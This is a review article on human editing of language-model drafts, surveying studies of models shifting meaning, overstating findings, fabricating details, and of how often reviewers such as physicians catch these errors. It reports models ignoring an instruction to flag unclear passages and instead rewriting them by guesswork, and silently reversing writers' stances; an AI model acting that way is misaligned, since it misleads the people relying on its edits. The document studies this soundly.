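# Human correction of language-model drafts: errors of meaning, authorship and honesty

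## What an error of meaning is and what it takes to correct one

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Many people now ask these products for a letter, a report or a paragraph, receive fluent prose within seconds, edit it and put their name on it. The editing matters because whoever signs the text is responsible for it.

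A *model draft* is text that a language model wrote, or a human text that a model substantially rewrote, and that a person then edits. An *error of meaning* is wording that departs from what the source supports or the writer believes, even if it reads well. Examples include a misplaced decimal point or a missing "perhaps", but not typing mistakes or clumsy sentences.

### Three ways of working

When a writer gives the model a prompt ("tell the parents that the school trip has moved to May") and lets it write the message, almost everything specific in the result comes from the model. The editor can check those details only against the prompt, the outside world and their own knowledge.

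A writer can also ask the model to tighten their own text or make it more formal. An editor can then compare the result with the original. This is worth doing after a modest request too, because *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found large shifts in meaning even when the instruction was to make minimal edits.

The writer can also give the model somebody else's text, such as a research paper or a set of interview notes, and ask for a summary. This case also has an original, but it is longer than the draft, and the writer often wanted the summary to avoid reading all of it.

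Economists at OpenAI and Harvard have sorted ChatGPT messages by purpose. National Review reported that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, including by editing, critiquing or translating it. The newsletter forklightning broke down the same data and put editing or critiquing supplied text at 10.6% of all messages, the largest category of writing use. So users who want help with writing more often supply a text that already has a meaning than ask for a new one.

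### One sentence, altered five ways

Suppose a writer has read a small trial of a migraine drug (an invented one) and wants to report it like this:

> In a trial of 38 adults, the drug may have cut migraine days by about two a month, though not in patients over 65, and a third of those who took it felt sick.

If the sentence said "four a month" instead of "two a month", it would contain a *factual error*, an error of meaning that someone can demonstrate by looking something up. The editor could check the number against the trial's table of results in perhaps a minute. People made this kind of error long before models did. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, cite the case of an author who wrote of "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

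If the model adds "as Ostrell and Vane found in a larger trial in 2019" and no such trial took place, the addition is a *fabrication*, a factual error in which the model invents a source, a quotation or an event. The editor can't catch it by checking the migraine paper and has to search a library database. If the reference exists, the editor also has to read it, because a real paper can fail to support the sentence that cites it. The serious errors that Baethge and Jergas describe include a confident claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, whose sources never mentioned the condition.

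Deleting "may have" next leaves the claim that the drug "cut migraine days by about two a month". The number is still right, but "may" was a *hedge*, a word that limits a claim, and without it the sentence is an *overstatement*, a claim stronger than the evidence allows. To see this, the editor has to know how good the evidence was, including whether the trial had a comparison group and how uncertain the two-day estimate was. A results table isn't enough unless the editor can interpret it.

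An *omission* can overstate a finding even when every remaining word is accurate. If a draft leaves out "though not in patients over 65", a finding about some adults becomes a finding about adults in general. Omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page marks the gap, so the editor must go back to the source, or remember it well, and ask what is missing. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) describes how models' summaries of research can broaden a conclusion in the same way, by leaving out details that limit its scope.

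Finally, a draft can keep every fact but rearrange them in a way that changes the meaning: "A third of those who took the drug felt sick, and although it may have cut migraine days by about two a month in a trial of 38 adults, it did not do so in patients over 65." The writer meant to report modest promise, but readers will come away with a warning. Checking the sources won't reveal this error, so the editor has to compare the sentence with the intended impression. When such a change alters which side a text takes, or how firmly, it is called a *stance shift*.

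These labels overlap. A version has *lost nuance* if it drops any hedge, condition, exception or emphasis that the source or writer intended. The last three versions all do this, and the one without "may have" is also an overstatement.

### Checking a fact and checking a degree of confidence

An editor can correct a wrong number or an invented citation by checking an outside source. To correct the other alterations, the editor has to judge how strong the evidence is, or what they themselves think and how firmly.

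In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the certainty a text expresses from the truth of its claims. In their example, a chest X-ray report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the patient's breastbone, but a model's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause. The paraphrase may well be true, but it still misreports what the radiologist knew, so fact-checking alone can't catch this kind of error.

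Medicine has a partial remedy in GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence that comes with standard wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out this wording. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. Below that, the effects are "very uncertain". *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian task force on preventive care, grades "will", "probably" and "may" in the same way. In a text that follows this code, deleting "may" raises a claim from low certainty to high, and anyone who has the ratings can prove the overstatement almost as easily as a wrong dose.

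Most writing has no such code behind it. A columnist who believes that a policy "probably" worked usually hasn't decided whether that means a 60% chance or a 90% chance. When the model returns "the policy worked", the columnist has no exact belief to compare it with. They may feel slightly uneasy, or decide on reflection that they agree.

Readers also differ over how certain a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge which of two versions of a text expressed more certainty, and their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled reported how well raters agreed on whether a citation misrepresented its source, with an average of 0.73 on a comparable scale. The tasks and raters differed too much for a clean comparison, but one would expect less agreement about certainty than about misrepresentation.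 This disagreement also complicates scoring editors on overstatement, because an editor who doesn't restore a missing "may" might be careless or might read the sentence differently from the scorer.

### Noticing, diagnosing, repairing

Linda Flower and John Hayes, who proposed an influential account of the writing process around 1980, included "accuracy of meaning" among the things a writer reviews, according to Writing Commons' *Problem-Solving Strategies for Writers*. Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* describes how Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia then split correction into three steps: compare the text with the intention, diagnose the problem, and operate on the text to repair it.

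Bereiter and Scardamalia argue that writers miss errors because most of them read their own mental version of a text instead of the words in front of them. This is a particular risk when a model has revised the writer's own paragraph, because the writer already knows what it is supposed to mean. When the model has written a draft from a bare prompt, however, the writer may have no mental version to compare it with.

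An editor can notice a problem and still misdiagnose it. For example, an editor might sense a problem in "the drug cut migraine days by about two a month", decide that the sentence is dull, and change "cut" to "slashed".

A sound diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair. An editor who knows that a claim is too broad might restore "may" when the draft had left out an exception for patients over 65, which makes the sentence vaguer and leaves it misleading. Some repairs also introduce new errors, as *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) observed among people editing model-written video descriptions.

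An editor can take a shortcut by rewriting the whole passage and hoping that the problems disappear. Becker reports a 1986 experiment by Flower and colleagues in which writers turned a sports coach's letter into a handout for students. The researchers had planted problems in the letter so that they could count how many the writers dealt with. Expert writers detected only 58% of them, yet 91% were gone from the finished handouts. Students who tried to rewrite the letter added many new problems. The experts' result is encouraging for faults of organisation or tone, but it probably doesn't apply to errors of meaning. If "four a month" is wrong, an editor who rephrases it without checking the source will repeat the wrong number.

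### Why a draft may get a lighter reading than it needs

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, traces the idea to research on aviation. He hypothesizes that people may be especially prone to it with open-ended text, because checking a conclusion can take much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. If he is right, an editor who wants to save time always has a reason to check less than they should.

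*Anchoring* is the influence of a first version on the judgement of whoever revises it. It doesn't require any special trust in machines, so a colleague's draft could have the same effect. An anchored editor asks whether the existing sentence is acceptable, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have written it. In one case from *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, a draft contained an instruction to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees where the video showed a turn of 90, and nearly every editor left the error uncorrected.

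Fluent prose may also make errors harder to notice. Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information *processing fluency*, and *Processing of veracity cues* summarises work that links it to judging statements true. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* describes how people asked how many animals Moses took on the ark were more likely to notice that it should have been Noah when the typeface was hard to read. The same paper cites contrary evidence, in which an easily read infographic helped people identify false health news. Much of this research varies fonts and contrast, so its findings may not apply to well-written sentences. Sánchez also calls it plausible but untested that a model's assured language conveys more confidence than its content deserves.

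*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a paper on the use of language models in clinical records, notes that the models' output is fluent whether or not it is correct. An editor who slows down only at awkward sentences will therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

### Catch rates, and what "reliably" means

The *catch rate* is the share of a draft's errors that the editor finds and corrects. In a hypothetical example, a draft contains 5 factual errors and 10 overstatements, and its editor catches 90% of the factual errors and 40% of the overstatements.

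| | Factual errors | Overstatements |
|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 5 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 40% |
| Left on average | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| Chance of catching all | 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% | 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10,000 |

The bottom row assumes that each catch is independent of the others. Real catches probably aren't, since a tired editor misses several errors in the same draft. In the extreme case, an editor catches every overstatement in four drafts out of ten and none in the other six. The catch rate is still 40%, and an average of 6 overstatements remain per draft, but the chance of a clean draft rises from almost zero to 40%.

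Even with a rate of 90%, about two such drafts in five would go out with at least one factual error. That matters where a single error can do harm. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which evaluated model-written letters to cancer patients, points out that supervised drafting assumes that reviewers will detect every critical error. The overall figure for the example is misleading, because the editor catches 8.5 of the 15 errors on average, or 57%, which is not their rate for either kind of error.

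Catch rates also leave out the errors that an editor adds. An editor who put "may" in front of every verb would catch every overstatement but make the well-supported claims too weak. The measure should therefore count all the errors in the finished text, both those that survived and those the editor added. An editor corrects a given kind of error *reliably* if the finished text regularly contains no more errors of that kind than the same person would have left when writing unaided.

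The standard is human writing, because no method would meet a standard of perfection. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies covering some 32,000 citations in medical writing and found that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously so. In a paper with 30 such citations, that is about five errors, two or three of them serious. The material dates from 1984 to 2022, so very few of the errors can have come from today's models, and the error rate did not improve over the period. Rates varied widely between studies, and the total includes the milder fault of citing a review instead of the original research. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that human writers overstated around 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media.

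The baseline for human error is incomplete. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that since language models arrived, research has focused on their errors and largely neglected people's. Its own evidence comes from published corrections, which show what kinds of mistakes people make but can't show how often, because they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

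Suppose the writer in the table would leave an average of one factual error and three overstatements in a text they wrote themselves. When they correct the model's draft, they leave half as many factual errors but twice as many overstatements. By the definition above, they are reliable on facts but unreliable on how strongly claims are stated. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the text is for.

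## How language models change meaning: comparisons of texts

Researchers compare original texts with a model's uncorrected versions to find out how many errors an editor should catch. They have done this with student essays, summaries of research, draft journal articles and business letters. Their percentages aren't directly comparable because they counted different things as changes.

### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

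In 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, 86 university students each drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, covering anything from word choice to evidence and reasoning, and the students then revised. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Anthropic's claude-haiku. They could then compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

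Each model received five instructions. General revision, "minimal" edits and grammar correction matter more here, because the other two (finishing the essay from its first paragraph and expanding it) invite new content.

The researchers measured change in two main ways. The first uses *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They reduced these lists to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most, and plotted every essay before and after revision. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into a part of the plot that contained no student's essay.

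The second measure compares word frequencies. Let P be the share of the first draft that each word makes up, Q the same shares for the revision, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all words. The result is 0 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. If a reviser removes words that made up a quarter of the draft and puts entirely new ones in their place, it is 0.25.

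The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general instruction, claude-haiku averaged 0.476, and gpt-5-mini reached nearly three times the students' level, with many essays above 0.7. Abdulhai and colleagues call these averages "distances", which is also the usual name for the square root of the divergence. The figures are therefore safer to compare with each other than to read as shares of words replaced.

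With the expert comments included, the three models' averages for "minimal" edits ranged from 0.570 to 0.616, so claude-haiku replaced more of the vocabulary under the "minimal" instruction than under the general one. The prompts in the appendix explain why. The paper describes this condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which asks for a new essay of the same length. The finding that models distort meaning even when people ask for minimal edits is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people ask for light editing.

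The grammar prompt ("Revise this essay for grammar") is a better test, and it produced much smaller shifts. Without expert comments, gemini-2.5-flash moved the essays by an average of 0.039 when correcting grammar and 0.347 under the "minimal" prompt, as measured with the embedding program MiniLM. For gpt-5-mini, the figures were 0.051 and 0.240. Adding the comments increased the shift from grammar edits. Measured with a second embedding program, it rose from 0.012 to 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. This is to be expected, since many of the comments asked for changes of content, which conflicts with a request to correct grammar.

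### A grammar edit, phrase by phrase

Even a small shift in meaning can do a lot of damage. One student ended an essay by doubting that America was ready for self-driving cars, and claude-haiku revised the passage for grammar.

| The student | claude-haiku |
|---|---|
| "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" |
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
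| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" |
| (nothing) | "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages" |

None of the student's phrases contained a grammatical error. In the first row, the revision adds an end date for the tension and a reason it ended. The reference to production costs may come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert's comments, but it is not a grammatical correction.

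In the second row, the student thought that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages, but in the revision the disadvantages do not outweigh the advantages. The model seems to have replaced two informal nouns with formal ones and put them in the wrong order. It also deleted "persistent", which showed that the problems would not soon go away.

Without "perhaps", a tentative conclusion becomes definite. The last addition, however, favors the cars, because it assumes that they have advantages and that the country will adopt them once it can do so efficiently. The writer was unsure whether America was ready, but now seems sure that it isn't ready yet and eventually will be.

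An attentive reader could catch the reversal without seeing the original, because the new sentence makes no sense. If the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, they are no reason to wait. But the reader would have to compare the two texts to notice that "perhaps" is missing.

The example also shows that both measures can miss a reversal of meaning. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" contain the same words, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0. Embeddings take account of word order, but reversing one clause in a whole essay will barely change the essay's position on the map.

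### Reading the revisions

The appendix to the paper prints several essays in full with gpt-5-mini's revisions, and these are more informative than the averages.

One sceptical student wrote that trials of self-driving cars were "proving" that the cars created more danger than the convenience was worth. In gpt-5-mini's grammar edit, the trials "suggest" that the cars "may" do so. The student concluded that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance than a help, but the edit made this only "likely" and limited it to "in the near term". The edit also added a closing call for "cautious, well-regulated testing", which the student had not proposed. The student had listed Washington, D.C. alongside Nevada, Florida, Michigan and California as places testing the cars, and both the grammar edit and gpt-5-mini's "minimal" edit wrongly described all five as states.

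An enthusiastic student hoped that traffic incidents "could eventually cease". The grammar edit changed this to a claim that self-driving cars "could substantially reduce" crashes. It also added a list of worries about hacking, software failures and lost jobs. The expert probably asked for objections, since the student also added some when revising, but the model chose which ones to include in its edit. The "minimal" edit changed a price of up to $100,000 per vehicle to "tens of thousands of dollars".

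Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. In these essays, though, gpt-5-mini toned down both the enthusiast and the sceptic, which better fits a drift towards the middle. That drift also fits the paper's separate trial of people writing with a chatbot, in which the heaviest users produced more neutral essays. But a handful of essays revised by one model isn't enough evidence to decide between the two interpretations.

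A third student was wary of the cars and would not have bought one. In the second draft, the student went further and argued that society should not popularise them, adding paragraphs on inattention and lost jobs. The general revision by gpt-5-mini instead supported "continued development and careful integration". The writer and the model both changed the argument considerably, in opposite directions. Revision is sometimes meant to change meaning, but the model's version is an error of meaning because the writer didn't believe it. Distance on a map can't measure whether a writer believes what a revision says.

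### How far the essay results go

An embedding reflects vocabulary and tone as well as claims. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, while the students usually changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%. Turning 86 chatty essays into formal prose could move them all in one direction on the map even if every argument stayed the same. Somebody would have to read each pair of drafts to find out how often the models altered a claim. The paper reports that models frequently changed the writer's conclusion, but it supports this with examples rather than a count.

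All three models are also among the smaller, cheaper ones their makers offer, and larger or newer models might do better. The paper calls one of the three Claude 3.5 Haiku in some places and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another.

The students also never saw the models' versions of their essays. A writer who had seen the reversed comparison might have corrected it in seconds, so these results describe the text an editor would receive. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether editors catch such changes.

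### Two reviews of the same paper

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for effects in professional writing, using peer reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. Pangram, a commercial detector, had classified 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews as written by a model. The researchers took about 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as fully human and one classified as fully machine-written. Both groups of reviews covered the same papers, so the choice of papers could not explain differences between them. The model GPT-4o then picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

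| Point raised | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Overclaiming, as a weakness | 3% | 3% |

The machine-written reviews focused less than the human ones on whether a paper was clear and more on whether its method would generalise or scale. Both kinds mentioned overclaiming about equally often.

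They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The abstract describes this gap of 0.3 as "a full point". According to the introduction, the models roughly doubled the emotional language in the student essays, but the results show increases of between 24% and 54%. The paper overstates both findings, which shows that human writing is an imperfect standard of accuracy.

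The review comparison can't show that a model changed anyone's opinion. Reviewers chose whether to use one, and those who did may already have been busier, more lenient or less expert. Some may have made up their own minds and asked only for help with the wording. There is no record of what any of them meant to say, so the reviews can't be compared with what was intended.

Another complication is that the detector, as the researchers acknowledge, can make mistakes and "introduce correlations". If it tends to label bland, generic reviews as machine-written, for example, the reviews it labels that way will look bland and generic whoever wrote them. The differences in the table are large enough that detector error probably doesn't explain all of them. Even so, the paper's claim that models have begun to change the criteria by which researchers judge science needs evidence about individual reviewers'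 judgements before and after they used a model.

### Summaries that broaden the science

A summary has to leave things out, so anyone scoring one must decide in advance which losses count. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee looked for three grammatical signs that a summary's conclusion was broader than the original's.

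The first is a *generic*, a statement about a whole category without a limiting word or figure such as "many" or "75%". One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide was superior to a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. A model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

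The second sign is a change from past to present tense, which presents a finding about a sample as generally true. One trial found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats, and the summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The third sign is a change from description to advice. One abstract supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for people with heart disease, and the summary recommended that doctors consider it as "a preferred dietary approach". A text with at least one of these signs in its results counted as *generalised*, and any other text as *restricted*.

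Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles, from ten models, the newest of which date from early 2025. Two specialists coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. The coders' agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Belem and colleagues' readers agreed far less about certainty, presumably because it is harder to recognise than a present-tense verb.

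Across all models and settings, the odds that a summary of an abstract was generalised were twice those for the abstract itself. The models differed enormously, and medical abstracts show this best, because only 20 of the 100 originals contained a generalised conclusion. (Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already did, which left the models little room to make things worse.) Six models summarised the medical abstracts both with a plain request and with one that told them not to introduce any inaccuracies:

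| Model | Generalised summaries out of 100, plain request | Out of 100, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models worse, and DeepSeek's figure nearly doubled. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracy might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test the idea. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, helped. The odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

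The paper also reports that newer models tended to generalise more than older ones. The ChatGPT and LLaMA models in the table did generalise more than their predecessors, but ChatGPT-4.5, OpenAI's most recent model at the time, produced only 41 generalised summaries. These results are too uneven to support a guess about how the models of late 2026 would score.

The researchers also compared the models with human experts, using NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarise new research for other experts. The experts' summaries of 100 clinical articles were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. An odds ratio of that size would, for example, raise a rate of 20% to about 55%. However, the comparison included only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek, and left out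 Claude, whose summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. The experts also set a high standard, because press officers or journalists, who have reasons to make findings sound exciting, might well have done worse.

A more basic objection is that a generalised sentence can be justified. After reading a good trial, many careful people would say that coffee "doesn't increase" irregular heartbeats. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this and did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted. They judged the summaries by fidelity to the source, which somebody who asks for a summary can reasonably expect. The 89 generalised summaries from LLaMA 3.3 70B therefore can't all be counted as harmful errors, and an editor would have to check each one against its source to decide. That decision matters in the dulaglutide example, because the summary omits the dose, the 26 weeks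 and the conditions on who took part.

### Copyediting with a model and with a person

Comparisons with professional editors are much smaller, but they show what a person does differently with the same text. In *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, August, Gray and colleagues (2026) judged every change in three edited versions of eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan health researchers. One version was edited by a professional copyeditor, one by the free version of the grammar checker Grammarly, and one by a University of Michigan service built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

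The model made about three times as many changes as the copyeditor. Of its 83 changes for readability, the researchers judged 51 to be improvements, 20 neutral and 12 harmful. The copyeditor made 21 such changes, 19 of which improved the text. These judgements concern how well the text read, so the 12 harmful changes aren't necessarily errors of meaning. But the model also removed ten pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table.

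The prompt told the model to leave unclear passages alone and state that they were unclear. The copyeditor flagged seven such passages and the model flagged none. August and colleagues report that the model instead revised unclear text according to its own interpretation. This makes later correction harder, because readers can see that a muddled sentence has a problem, but once the model has replaced it with a clear sentence based on a guess, only the author can tell whether the guess was right.

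The comparison somewhat favoured the copyeditor, who saw the whole papers while the model received one paragraph at a time. The judges also worked with her on the same training programme and may have been inclined to approve of her changes. Still, none of her edits referred to other parts of the papers, and a lack of wider context wouldn't explain why the model ignored an instruction. In an earlier project, *Will ChatGPT's Free Language Editing Service Level the Playing Field* (2023), a writing scholar and six researchers who were not native speakers of English tried ChatGPT as an editor of their own work and similarly concluded that people should temper their optimism about it. According to August and colleagues, many of those researchers noticed that it seemed to "fancy up" their prose and weren't sure that this was an improvement.

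Daniël Janssen and colleagues at Utrecht University compared ChatGPT with three editors who each had more than twenty years' experience. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *Can artificial intelligence replace your company's editor?*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. The editors revised four Dutch business letters on subjects such as maternity leave and sickness benefits, and ChatGPT rewrote the same letters under three prompts. The editors made the letters easier to read and introduced no factual errors.

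ChatGPT did almost as well when the prompt specified B1, an intermediate level on the European scale of language proficiency. It did worse when the prompt asked more vaguely for a "reader-focused" text. In a letter about an employee's maternity benefits, it congratulated the employer on the coming expansion of its team, apparently because it had counted the baby as a new employee. An eight-step prompt that the researchers based on the professionals' way of working led to several factual errors about the payment of medical benefits.

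The test is too small to show that B1 is a safe instruction. Four letters and three prompts make twelve texts, and Petrova notes that the model had only one attempt at each. A second run might have put the mistakes in different places. But the failure of the most elaborate prompt is consistent with the finding that asking for accuracy in scientific summaries backfired, so giving a model more detailed instructions to work carefully doesn't guarantee that it will.

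### Which changes recur

The most consistent finding is that models change more than people do. All three models in the essay study replaced more words than the students did, and GPT-4o replaced more than a copyeditor did. The extra changes take an editor time to check even when all of them are harmless, because one that matters may be among dozens.

Models also tend to fill in what a writer left open. Different models doing different tasks added the date when the tension would end, the meaning of an unclear passage and the congratulations to the employer. None of the studies counted such additions across a large sample, so their frequency is unknown, but they appeared even where the instructions should have ruled them out.

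Whether a model makes claims stronger or weaker depends on the text. In summaries of research, most models dropped limits that the scientists had put on their claims. In the printed essays, gpt-5-mini mostly added limits to the students' bold claims. This may be because models pull a text towards a typical level of confidence, which is higher than that of a medical abstract and lower than that of a student with a strong opinion. These studies didn't test that explanation. If it's right, an editor can't protect the meaning by always softening a model's claims or always strengthening them.

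How often summaries generalise depends heavily on the model. With the same plain request and the same medical abstracts, the number of generalised summaries per 100 ranged from 19 for Claude 2, one fewer than in the originals, to 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Prompts matter too, but their effects don't reliably carry over to other models. The instruction that raised DeepSeek's figure from 46 to 87 lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24, so a prompt that works well with one model needs testing again when the writer switches to another.

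## Whether reviewers catch errors: experiments with faulty drafts

Comparing texts shows what a model got wrong, but not how many of those errors an editor would correct. To measure this catch rate, researchers need a list of the errors in a draft, which they get by planting errors or auditing the draft. They then count how many remain after editing. Much of this work comes from medicine, where a missed error can harm a patient.

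### Four faulty replies among eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, simulated answering patients' online messages with the help of a model's drafts, a task many American doctors now do every day. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 participating primary care physicians came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages, all with draft replies they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained a serious error.

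Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four faulty drafts. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

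Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that each of four errors in drafted replies to patients got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Only five physicians, or 25%, flagged the missed ketoacidosis. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, so the catch rates for the other three errors must have been close to 35%. One physician caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

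For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it unchanged. At least four others, and perhaps as many as eight, edited the message without correcting the error. Anyone who checked only whether physicians had edited the draft would have mistaken this second group for careful reviewers.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% that the drafts were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, a physician who called them accurate was right about most of them, so these answers don't prove overconfidence. The survey asked about the drafts in general, and a physician can judge a tool fairly and still read a dangerous message too quickly. Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts contributed to the missed errors, because people pay less attention when a tool is usually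 right.

A bigger weakness of the simulation is that all 20 physicians worked from the faulty drafts. Their review failed to stop most of the errors, but nobody knows how many of those errors they would have made without a model. Some might have given outdated vaccine advice from memory or mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own.

The sample is also small. If 5 out of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate among similar physicians is roughly 11% to 47%. For 7 out of 20, it is roughly 18% to 57%. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a competent professional can miss serious errors when reviewing a draft, but it doesn't reliably show which errors are the hardest to catch.

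### What doctors leave out without a model

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, supplied part of the missing baseline. Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases from a hospital in Seoul. After an hour's break they did the same cases again in a different order, this time editing drafts from a small language model that the researchers had trained on the hospital's records. This produced 300 notes written without a draft and 300 edited drafts.

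The researchers audited the model's 50 drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the fabrication, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This result is far better than the one from the patient messages, but it comes from a single error, and the physicians had all written up the same case earlier that day.

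For the six omissions, the researchers checked what each physician had written by hand. Of the 36 relevant notes, 21 left out the same item as the draft.

If the physicians restored none of the missing items when they edited the drafts, all 36 edited notes would lack the item. But 21 of the handwritten notes lacked it too, so the drafts would account for 15 extra omissions rather than 36. If the physicians restored the items as often as they had included them by hand, the drafts would account for no extra omissions. Song and colleagues don't report how many of the edited notes restored the items, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 15.

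This comparison is still a little unfair to the model because it starts from the items the model left out. A physician writing by hand will also forget things that the model's draft would have included, and someone would have to audit the handwritten notes just as carefully to find them.

The 21 notes don't support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the missing items were of low salience and not critical to safety, because doctors may often leave out something important, especially in a busy emergency department. In the message simulation, three-quarters of the physicians left the missed ketoacidosis uncorrected, even though ketoacidosis in a child is serious. The baseline shows that the model's omissions were ordinary, but a specialist would have to look at each one to decide whether it mattered.

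Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which kind they were reading.

| | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts scored higher on every measure than the notes the same physicians wrote without the model, and the median time to produce a note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. But the unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited ones on completeness and correctness. The physicians made the drafts more concise, and presumably cut some material worth keeping.

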